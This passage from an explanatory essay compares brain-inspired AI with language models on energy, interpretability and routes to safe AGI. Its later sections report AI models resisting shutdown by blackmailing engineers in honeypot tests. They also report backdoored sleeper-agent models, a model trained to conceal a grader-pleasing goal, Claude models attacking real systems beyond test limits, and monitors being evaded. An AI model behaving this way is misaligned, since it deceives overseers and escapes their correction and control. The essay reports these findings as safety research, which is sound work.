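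They compared it with ordinary models on the H100 and on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. The scores are averages over six multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would give about 33%. The energy figures are for generating text 1,000 tokens long:

| Model and chip | Joules per token | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted model on Loihi 2 | 0.41 | 39.6% |
| Adapted model on H100 | 10.1 | 39.6% |
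| Transformer of the same size on H100 | 5.6 | 41.1% |
| Qwen, a transformer with 500 million weights, on Jetson | 0.79 | 51.1% |

Loihi 2 used about half as much energy as the Jetson, but its model was much less accurate than Qwen. Abreu and colleagues think better training could narrow the gap. The Loihi figures are estimates from a preliminary version. Some of the saving may also come from lower precision, since the transformers used 16-bit numbers.

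The middle rows help separate the chip's effect on energy use from the algorithm's. Moving the same model from the H100 to Loihi 2 cut its energy use by a factor of 25. But on the H100, the adapted model used nearly twice as much energy as the transformer. Both results understate how efficient the H100 would be in a data centre, because it was processing one text at a time. Commercial services process many at once, so each weight they fetch from memory serves several users.

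When the models only had to read text, the H100 did much better. At 16,000 tokens it used 0.9 millijoules per token with the adapted model and 3.8 with the transformer, while Loihi 2 used 3.7. The energy saving on the H100 came from the adapted model's running memory, which stays the same size as the text grows and works on ordinary chips.

The energy case for Loihi 2 is stronger when data arrives in a slow, steady stream. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) tested it on removing noise from live audio, with a new slice of sound every 8 milliseconds. Loihi 2 used 1,128 microjoules per slice, and a Jetson running the same type of network used 36,528. The Jetson's figure fell to 3,720 when it processed ten slices together, though it would then have to wait for all ten to arrive. The Jetson also used 32-bit numbers, and a better-optimised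 version could reduce the difference further.

Some tasks suit these chips even better. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* describes a chip modelled on the cerebellum that responds only to unexpected events. In simulated tests it detected irregular heartbeats with 98% accuracy, and according to the article's headline it uses 10,000 times fewer calculations. A heart monitor can skip most of its input because normal beats are much alike, but a language model writing a proof can skip far less. Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to take on specialised jobs alongside conventional processors.

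### SpikingBrain: spikes in a converted transformer

Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, tried to bring the brain's sparse signals to much larger language models. They started with Qwen2.5, an existing transformer with 7 billion weights, changed its attention and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. They also converted the numbers passing between its layers into counts of spikes:

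threshold = average size of the numbers ÷ *k*

spike count = number ÷ threshold, rounded to the nearest whole number

Suppose four units have values of 0.1, −0.2, 1.3 and 0.4, and *k* is 1. Their average size is 0.5, so the spike counts are 0, 0, 3 and 1. A suitable chip would do no work for the first two units. It would add the third unit's weights three times and the fourth's once, then multiply the total by 0.5. The result is approximate because the chip treats 1.3 as 1.5 and 0.4 as 0.5. A larger *k* makes the values more accurate but produces more spikes.

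Pan and colleagues report that 69% of the signals were zero. They call the models' accuracy "comparable" to that of open transformers, a looser standard than matching the Qwen model they started from. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), a later paper from the same project, reports a theoretical energy saving of more than 40-fold for the first model, relative to 16-bit arithmetic.

The energy saved depends on the arithmetic the original model uses. By Horowitz's figures, replacing a 16-bit multiplication and addition with one 8-bit addition cuts energy use by a factor of 50. If the original model already used 8-bit numbers, the saving would be less than eightfold. Most of the theoretical gain therefore comes from using numbers with fewer bits, which engineers can also do in an ordinary transformer. These calculations leave out the energy needed to fetch weights from memory.

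The spikes themselves save little energy on a graphics chip (GPU). Pan and colleagues explain that a GPU runs on a fixed clock and can't stay idle until a spike arrives. On GPUs, their software replaces each train of spikes with a single whole number. To get the full energy savings, the model would have to run on a chip that works only when signals arrive.

On ordinary hardware, SpikingBrain did start its answer to a 4-million-token text more than 100 times sooner. This speed-up came from changing the attention. A standard attention layer needs about 8 trillion comparisons for a text that long. Half of SpikingBrain's attention layers compare each token with only about the previous 4,000, so each layer needs about 16 billion comparisons. The others keep a running summary of the earlier text. Pan and colleagues compare this summary to human memory, but many other teams use the same methods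 without appealing to the brain.

### The planning model from Graz

In July 2026 Graz University of Technology (2026) announced a brain-inspired planning model that it said "consumes significantly less energy" than deep networks or large language models. *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the model in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, measures how well the model plans and how many steps it takes. The paper contains no energy measurements and no test against a language model.

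The model draws on research into the hippocampus more than the neocortex. It learns a map in which each situation is a point and each action is a movement:

predicted next point = current point + movement caused by the action

score of an action = how far that movement points towards the goal

If the goal lies three units east and one unit north, moving one unit east scores 3, north scores 1 and west scores −3. The model adds random noise to the scores, chooses the best action available and repeats the process from the predicted point. The noise lets it produce different plans. The model learns with local rules and doesn't need backpropagation.

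In one test, the Graz model had to find the five shortest routes between two points in random networks of 32 to 160 points. Three exact search programs always found the best routes, while the model's routes were slightly longer in the larger networks. But the model visited far fewer points before producing its first route, and it didn't have to search again when the goal changed.

The number of points visited is a poor measure of energy because it leaves out the work of learning the map and choosing each action. The model first learned each network from 1,000 random journeys. To plan each step, it compared the direction of the goal with every possible action, using a map with 5,000 dimensions. If the largest networks were as densely connected as the smallest, they had about 560 actions, so each step took about 2.8 million multiplications. An ordinary search of 160 points probably needs far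 less arithmetic.

The second test was a puzzle in which the model had to take a shape apart into a fixed set of blocks. Lin and colleagues trained it on 18,000 shapes made of five blocks and tested it on 2,000 made of eight. It had the highest success rate, ahead of a deep reinforcement learning system and a standard planning method, especially when each program had fewer than 20 attempts. The designers had given it a preference for removing blocks that stick out, which substantially improved its results.

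Lin and colleagues expect the model to save energy on chips that compute inside their memory, where one operation could score all the actions at once, but they didn't test it on such a chip. Even if they had, comparing a program for routes and block puzzles with a language model would be weak evidence of how much energy general intelligence needs.

### What an inefficient AGI would cost to run

Byrnes calculates that AGI could be far less efficient than a brain and still be worth running. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, well below the $14.25 minimum wage in Massachusetts, where he lived. Byrnes had first written 10,000 times, but lowered the figure after a reader questioned the arithmetic. The reader had received a quote of about 40 cents per kilowatt-hour for space in a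 data centre, a price that also has to cover cooling and backup power.

| Power use compared with a brain | Power | Cost per hour at 10 cents | Cost per hour at 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $2 | $8 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $20 | $80 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 MW | $2,000 | $8,000 |

A machine that used 10,000 times as much energy as the brain would, at data-centre electricity prices, be too expensive for minimum-wage work, but it could still replace a well-paid engineer or lawyer. Even if it used a million times as much, a company might run it for a few weeks to prove that it worked.

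The chips would cost more than the electricity. About 15 H100s, with their servers and cooling, would use 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour. In 2025 each H100 rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour, so renting 15 would cost $30 to $45 an hour. An algorithm that needed fewer chips would save much more money than one that only used less power.

Energy efficiency is therefore unlikely to decide which kind of AGI arrives first. The first group to find a design that works could run it inefficiently at first and improve it later. Efficiency would have more effect on how many copies people could run and where. A robot whose computer drew 20 kilowatts would drain a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery in three hours.

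### Conventional AI is getting more efficient too

Improvements in conventional AI could also shrink any energy advantage from copying the brain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, December 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, the computation falls 1,000-fold in just under four years.

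Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent gains in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so efficient algorithms also help a laboratory by letting it run more experiments on the same chips.

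Ho's estimate covers training, but the energy needed to use models has also fallen quickly. Google reported that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of improvements to its models and software. The drop was unusually large, and the mix of prompts may have changed. But the reduction is close to SpikingBrain's theoretical 40-fold saving, and Google achieved it in a working service without switching to neuromorphic chips.

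If copying the cortex made AI 1,000 times more efficient, the gain would equal almost four years of progress at Ho's rate. Some conventional improvements, such as lower precision, would also help a cortical machine, so it might keep part of its advantage. But nobody has yet shown a brain-inspired system that matches a leading language model's abilities while using less energy.

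## Does copying the cortex make an AI easier to explain?

Even if a cortical machine used as much energy as a language model, it might be worth building because people could understand it better. Hawkins's design may be easier to understand because it stores objects as maps, keeps its knowledge in separate modules, and changes only a small part of its memory when it learns something new. An engineer might be able to look up what such a machine had learned.

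### Looking up what Monty believes

Engineers can inspect what the Thousand Brains Project's system, Monty, has learned, though only on a small scale so far. For example, an engineer can plot the points Monty has stored for a mug and see its shape. If the plot has no handle, Monty hasn't learned the handle yet.

The engineer can also use the evidence scores of Monty's hypotheses to trace how it reached a conclusion. Leadholm and colleagues plotted these scores while Monty explored a mug. The sensor moved onto the handle, jumped to the rim and went back to the handle. It detected red patches, some flat and some curved, which would also have fitted a bowl. At first the scores for the mug and two other objects were fairly even. After a few movements, only locations on the mug still had high scores. The engineer could use these scores to find which movements ruled out the other objects.

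The scores also give some idea of which mistakes to expect. In a test with ten objects, the scores grouped cups with cups, boxes with boxes and cutlery with cutlery. A yellow cup scored as very different from a mostly yellow box of sugar. An engineer could therefore expect Monty to confuse two cups more often than two yellow objects.

These records show what the system has inferred it is sensing and which observations led to that inference. They would help the owner of a robot work out why it had picked up the wrong bottle. But Monty only recognises objects, so its records can't show how people would find out why a more capable machine chose one business plan over another, or what it would do if its owners tried to stop it.

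The records are also readable partly because the designers named the objects and had the system represent them in three-dimensional space, which people can draw. Without the names, an engineer might find only "object 41", though a plot of it would still look like a mug.

### From 77 objects to 100,000 concepts

Monty stored about 4 million numbers for 77 objects, or about 52,000 per object. At that rate, 100,000 concepts would need about 5 billion numbers. 100,000 is a reasonable number of concepts, since Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects alone. Sharing parts between maps would reduce the total, but engineers would also have to follow the links between maps.

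If every concept were a physical object, the number of plots might be manageable. At one minute per plot, an engineer could look at all 100,000 in about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. However, many concepts have no shape to plot. Leadholm and colleagues write that the theory gives reference frames to everything, including abstract concepts in society and mathematics, but they tested only three-dimensional objects.

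To map fairness, as with algebra, someone would first have to define a location. They might place each case by how equal the shares are, how much each person contributed and how much each person needs. Cutting a cake into equal slices and paying people by the hour would then be in different places. But a fair trial has no shares to divide, so it would need other dimensions, such as whether the judge knows the defendant. Different people would choose different dimensions.

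This argument wouldn't apply to a machine that learned its own dimensions, but its engineers would have coordinates like (0.31, −2.6, 0.08) without names for the axes. A plot of them would show a cloud of dots with no recognizable pattern.

Some evidence suggests that brains use maps for more than physical space. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu and others taught volunteers to imagine birds whose necks and legs grew longer or shorter. Brain scans showed a six-fold pattern of activity like the one that appears when people navigate a place. However, the experimenters had chosen the two dimensions, and both were lengths. The result makes Hawkins's proposal more plausible, but it doesn't show how to read a map whose dimensions came from the brain rather than from an experimenter.

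### A short rule and a billion connections

Byrnes expects that people will be able to understand a brain-like AGI's learning rule but not its world model. He imagines a world model with 10 million unlabelled concepts and a billion connections between them. One entry might record that concept 1,984,357 implies concept 9,238,572 with a strength of 0.162. This might mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but a person couldn't tell that from the entry.

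Someone who spent one second on each connection would need almost 32 years without a break. The model would also keep changing. Byrnes estimates that a person consults and edits their own world model about five times a second. An inspection would soon be out of date unless the company paused the machine to check every edit, which would take away most of its speed.

Lillicrap and Kording explain why a better summary might not exist. A few rules are enough to play noughts and crosses well, but nobody has found a similarly short list for Go, where any small set of rules leaves out others that still matter a good deal. If someone could describe in readable terms what a trained Go network does, a programmer could write an equally strong program from that description, without training it. As of 2019, researchers could shrink networks that recognise photographs, but not easily below about 100,000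 numbers, and people couldn't understand the smaller versions either.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that averages can't describe a brain as well as they describe a gas. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well, even though it contains far more atoms than a brain has neurons, because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each neuron may be different, and its connections can reflect experiences from long ago, so an average over neurons would lose the knowledge that makes the brain useful.

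They acknowledge that real brains might be easier to understand than artificial networks, for example if brains turned out to be strongly modular. Their argument is also about understanding everything a system knows, which safety may not require. Owners who want to find out whether a machine is lying about its accounts don't need to know what it has learned about balloons, but they do need some way to find the relevant part and to be confident that they haven't missed another.

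### Neuroscience on a computer chip

Could better recordings of the contents solve the problem? In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. It has 3,510 transistors and ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Hobbyists had photographed it and worked out how every transistor was connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

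One method sorts the chip's transistors into types by their connections, as neuroscientists do with wiring maps of brains. It produced several types with different roles, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The types reflected a mixture of nearby and distant wiring. These patterns were real, but they were far from explaining how the chip computes.

Another method removes parts to see what stops working. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start:

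| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| None of the games started | 1,560 |
| Some games started and others didn't | the other 385 |

The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs when it starts and another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Jonas and Kording had perfect access to the chip, whose simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, but these methods still didn't reveal how it processes information.

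A documented design would give a cortical machine an advantage over a brain, but it would not explain what the machine had learned. Electrical engineering students understand chips like the MOS 6502 because teachers explain the registers, adders and instructions that the designers put there. A diagram of the chip does not explain the game's apes and barrels, because those are in the game's code, and the same chip can run other games. In a cortical machine, the learning algorithm would correspond to the chip and the learned model to the game. The machine would produce most of that model itself, without documentation.

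### Wentworth on labels

Engineers who want a system with readable contents can also try designs that are not based on the brain. In a Bayesian network, each node stands for something in the world and arrows show what causes what. One well-known example has arrows from the season to rain and to a garden sprinkler, from both of these to a wet pavement, and from the wet pavement to a slippery one. This network looks much easier to understand than a neural network.

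John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this impression comes mostly from the labels. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he points out that the mathematics doesn't depend on them. The same diagram could show the season affecting exercise and bedroom temperature, both affecting sleep, and sleep affecting the next day's work. To learn what an unlabelled node stands for, researchers would have to find out what it responds to in the world, which is also the hard part of understanding a neuron. Labels can also mislead, because a node called "tree" may not respond reliably to trees. Wentworth suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because they have no labels to make people think they understand the contents.

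This argument is weaker against Monty's maps than against the sprinkler diagram, because someone who deleted the word "mug" could recover it from the arrangement of the points. That advantage depends on geometry, so it doesn't extend to the concept of fairness.

Byrnes agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title overstated it. If a program solves a problem with 5 unlabelled numbers and a neural network needs 5,000, it's reasonable to call the program easier to understand. If the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, nobody can understand either one. Byrnes expects AGI to be like the second case whichever method its builders use.

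Others defended structured models on two grounds. First, people at least know the procedure a Bayesian network uses to turn stored knowledge into an answer. Researchers would consider it major progress to show that a neural network was running the same procedure, even if most of its nodes still had no names. Second, people write and maintain enormous programs, such as video game engines, that no single person fully understands. These are good reasons to prefer structure where it works, but people wrote those engines and chose each name as they went. Byrnes doubts that a program would stay as readable if it had to learn everything by itself, from the colour of tyres to the tricks of advanced mathematics.

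### Mayer's plan to design intelligence

Johannes Mayer wants to avoid the problem by designing intelligence directly instead of producing it through training. His 2024 proposal, *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, is to find the algorithms that build a world model and plan with it. Those algorithms would stay fixed while the world model changed, so people could reason about what the system might do. Mayer shares the hope that a mind built from an understandable algorithm will itself be understandable, though he isn't proposing to copy the cortex.

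Byrnes replied that programmers would never finish typing in facts like "tyres are black". If the machine instead learns the facts itself, he argued, it will fill its memory with unlabelled entries, and its goals will refer to those entries.

Mayer accepted that the world model would be hard to read but thought its design could make it easier. He compared this to the rule that programmers should avoid "goto", a command that jumps to another part of a program. Code that follows the rule is easier to read whatever the program is for. He also cited networks that learn a kind of clock arithmetic using a roundabout method involving waves. That method is much harder to follow than a line of ordinary code for the same task.

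Byrnes answered that the ordinary code is readable because it contains no unlabelled numbers, which won't be true of any AGI. He suggested comparing an image-recognition network of 100 million weights with 5 million lines of code full of meaningless variable names. He thought the code would be easier to understand, but not by enough to matter.

They also disagreed about what people could do with the structure once they understood it. Mayer suggested limiting how many steps ahead the machine searches, or working out the smallest set of concepts it needs for a task, so that it might never think about human psychology. Byrnes objected that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes, and it might take fewer than a good one. He added that a machine trying to design a better solar cell would benefit from understanding people, who could give it money and laboratories. In his view, the format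 of a world model has little to do with the difference between advising someone and manipulating them.

Byrnes is right that the rules that train and run a language model are already short and well understood. An understandable learning algorithm therefore wouldn't make a cortical machine easier to explain than existing AI. Any advantage would have to come from how the machine stores what it learns.

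*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* gives a reason to expect a useful difference there. A planner may need any fact about the world at any time, so it helps if the facts share a format. Researchers who worked out that format could read the whole world model instead of decoding one concept after another. This fits Hawkins's theory well. If every column stores its models in the same way, a method for reading one column might work on all of them.

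The same essay acknowledges that the evidence from language models is mixed. Researchers edited one model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked about the tower, it answered as if the tower were in Rome, but when asked about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. The fact didn't seem to be stored in one place that every part of the model could access. More capable systems may store information in a more unified format, but even researchers who knew that format would still have to work out what the information means.

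### Shorter wires

Some researchers have tested whether particular features of the brain make ordinary neural networks easier to read. A connection between two distant neurons costs a brain space and energy, but in an artificial network every connection costs the same. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each artificial neuron a position and charged the network for long connections:

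total loss = prediction error + λ × sum of (length of connection × size of weight)

The number λ sets how much the wiring matters. During training, the program also swapped neurons within a layer, along with their connections, whenever this shortened the wiring. These swaps don't change what the network computes. Liu and colleagues call the method brain-inspired modular training.

One network was trained on two unrelated formulas, each with its own two inputs. A drawing of the trained network clearly showed that it had split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Another network learned to add numbers on a 59-hour clock and formed three parts that combined their answers, a little like Hawkins's voting columns. Removing any one part reduced its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

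The clearer wiring usually made the networks less accurate:

| Task | Ordinary training | Brain-inspired training |
|---|---|---|
| Adding on a 59-hour clock | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 98.5% correct | 98.0% correct |
| Two unrelated formulas | loss of 0.0058 | loss of 0.0074 |
| Three formulas with shared terms | loss of 0.000011 | loss of 0.000085 |
| A formula calculated in stages | loss of 0.00012 | loss of 0.0013 |

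On digits, a drop of half a percentage point in accuracy means a third more mistakes. On the last formula, the loss was about 11 times as high, though still small. These networks were tiny, and most trained in minutes on a laptop's processor. The researchers could tell when a drawing made sense because they already knew the right formulas, but with a world model they would have no answer to compare it with.

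### Fewer wires

A neuron in the cortex connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. OpenAI researchers tested a similar limit on language models, though not for biological reasons. In an ordinary model, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model has more concepts than neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

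To see whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activity. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When they removed only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

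One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. One of its neurons detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention then carries the second neuron's value to the place where the quoted text should end. The circuit needs only nine connections, and its main parts have 41 in all, few enough for a researcher to trace the rest.

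Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or, if the list is nested inside another, two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. If the average is high, the model uses two brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets among its first 10 symbols, for an average of 0.2. By the 40th symbol, with no new brackets, the average has fallen to 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a single bracket among 10 symbols. The model did close long nested lists wrongly, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

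This is one of the best examples of a useful explanation. The researchers understood the contents well enough to predict an error they hadn't seen, and the prediction also held for models they hadn't analyzed. But each explanation took a researcher about a day, and they had chosen the three circuits they studied closely because those looked simple. Some of the neurons also responded to things outside the test tasks.

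*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models have a meaning that people can state and check, far more than in ordinary models. One of the ordinary models in the comparison, Pythia-70m, has only 70 million weights.

Sparse weights have much bigger drawbacks than short wiring. Gao and colleagues call their models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they will probably never match the most capable ones. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to read but worse at predicting code. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both readability and prediction, but they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of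 non-zero weights. As an alternative, they train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between them, so that people can study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one. The results of this approach are still preliminary.

### Modules named after parts of the brain

Engineers can also decide in advance what each part of a model is for. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and others split the layers of an existing language model into four modules, based on brain networks that support functions such as language, logic and social reasoning. They then trained each module to specialise. Removing one greatly reduced scores on tests that needed its speciality, and users could change the model's answers by sending more of the work to a particular module. The design caused little or no loss in performance, and the modular models matched or beat comparable ones on reasoning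 tests.

Modules offer a better trade-off than sparse weights, but they explain less. It helps to know that a model used its social module, but each module is still a large neural network with unlabelled contents. Removing a module to test its role is also the method that appeared to find a *Donkey Kong* transistor, although the result is easier to trust here because the modules had been trained for their roles.

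A reply to Mayer's proposal describes the more general danger that listing the faculties behind a behaviour can leave out part of the explanation. For example, someone might explain how people get a sofa through a doorway by listing one faculty that recognises the sofa, another that does the geometry and a third that plans the movements. That list doesn't explain where the concept of a sofa came from or why the movers don't want to scratch the door.

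### What people can read in ordinary language models

A cortical design would have to be compared with what researchers can already learn about ordinary language models. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained a second network to replace parts of the model with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. People can often label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. The team then traced how the features affected one another on a particular prompt.

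When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which was evidence that the model had taken a step it never wrote down. The model also added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer along one path and working out the last digit along another. When it was asked how it had done this, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one. The researchers found that this explanation was wrong only by examining the model's internal computation.

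The team reported that the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that it took hours to trace what the model did with a prompt of a few dozen words. The method didn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. Gao and colleagues warn that the features used in this kind of work simplify computations that researchers only partly understand, so a circuit may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model.

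Google DeepMind reported a more practical failure in the same month. Its researchers tried to detect harmful requests using features from a similar tool, a sparse autoencoder. A much simpler detector, which looks for a single direction in the model's activity, did better, especially on kinds of request that weren't in the training examples. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. A company can use a simple detector like this to find out that something is present in a model, but not how the model uses it.

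The most relevant test for safety may be whether people can find a goal that someone has hidden in a model. Also in March 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which one group trained a model to do whatever it believed automatic graders would reward, and to conceal this. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and found the goal using several methods, including sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

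Access to the contents evidently helped, even though nobody could read most of them. But the investigators knew there was something to find, and one of their best sources was the training data, which contained documents about the graders' habits. If a machine formed a bad goal through its own experience, there might be no such documents.

Researchers can't run this test on Monty because it has no goals to hide. Once a cortical system can pursue goals, they could hide the same goal in that system and in a transformer of similar ability, then count how many teams find it in each.

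## Which routes could lead to safe AGI?

Even if a cortical machine and a language model gave the same answers on every test their developers could devise, the developers couldn't infer from the safety of one that the other was safe too. The matching answers would cover only the situations that someone had tried.

### Why passing the same tests isn't enough

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic published a study in which they deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Tests dated 2023 would not reveal this behavior. Standard safety training mostly failed to remove it, especially in the largest models.

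Tests also can't rule out rare failures, even when nobody has hidden anything. If a system passes *N* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below about 3/*N*. After 10,000 tests, that limit is 3 in 10,000, so a million copies each making one such decision a day could still fail 300 times a day. This limit doesn't apply to situations unlike the tests.

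An AI's behaviour matters most in situations where it could actually succeed in going rogue, but these are also the hardest to test. Developers can't, for example, give an AI control of a power grid just to see what it does. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls these situations "dangerous inputs". He proposes getting an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, checking that it isn't faking, and studying how its behaviour carries over from one kind of input to another. Developers would need to understand this well enough to predict what the AI will do on dangerous inputs before it encounters any.

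A system that recognises tests may behave well only during them. It may also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the test environment online.

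But believing in a simulation can't explain everything. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not reduce the attacks. In all these tests, the models ran without the safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

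Showing that a system is safe therefore requires not only test scores but also evidence about why it behaves well, from its internals or from experiments on its training. Developers also have to show that the system isn't hiding abilities, and that they could limit the damage if they are wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) roughly follows this structure. It argues that the company's models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the possible harm. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models noticing tests more often than Anthropic believes, or changing suddenly as they get larger.

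A machine that learned throughout its life, as one modeled on the neocortex might, would need repeated safety tests because it would have changed slightly since the last ones.

### Six routes

The main proposals for safe AGI differ in where the safety is supposed to come from:

| Route | How it would work | Why it might be safe | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents | Learn from human text, then from training in good conduct, under monitoring | They start from human ideas, and developers can test them now | Plentiful and mixed | Good conduct may not carry over to new situations |
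| Cortex-like learners | Learn from experience, guided by a designed reward | Engineers choose the drives | No capable system to test | Nobody knows which reward to write |
| LeCun's world models | Plan actions that keep certain costs low | Every plan has to take the guardrails into account | Robot arms that move objects | Guardrails depend on what the model notices |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Estimate probabilities without pursuing goals | It has no stake in the outcome | Mostly theory | People can turn its answers into actions |
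| Whole brain emulation | Copy a particular person's brain | The copy would share that person's character | A simulated fly that can't learn | Both the map and the learning rules are missing |
| Hybrids | Use one kind of system to check another | Different systems may make different mistakes | Companies already use AI monitors | The systems may share blind spots |

### Language-model agents

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how well training in good conduct generalizes. They used fictional scenarios called honeypots, which give a model a strong goal and a chance to achieve it by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned, like Byrnes's cancer-curing machine, that being shut down would stop them from pursuing their goal.

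The team tried several ways to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The rates below are averages over three kinds of honeypot:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
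| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. In the advice examples, the person has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, so these examples look much less like the test than the others. Yet they worked as well as a dataset with 28 times as much text and gave the best result on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

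Training on scenarios like those in the blackmail test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained that way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The blackmail test alone was therefore not enough to show that the problem was solved.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents' benefit survived later reinforcement learning, which is relevant to Byrnes's worry that reinforcement learning will undo the good effects of imitating people. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, and the team doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating.

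Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less encouraging about alignment training as a whole. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he wrote that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, since Kutasov's team found that some training carries over well and some hardly at all. But developers have to find out by experiment which training carries over, and Kutasov's team says it doesn't fully understand why its best methods work.

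Monitoring is supposed to catch what training misses. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts that evade leading AI monitors by exploiting their blind spots. Lindsey's team now puts more effort into monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

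In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims for METR, an independent evaluator. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

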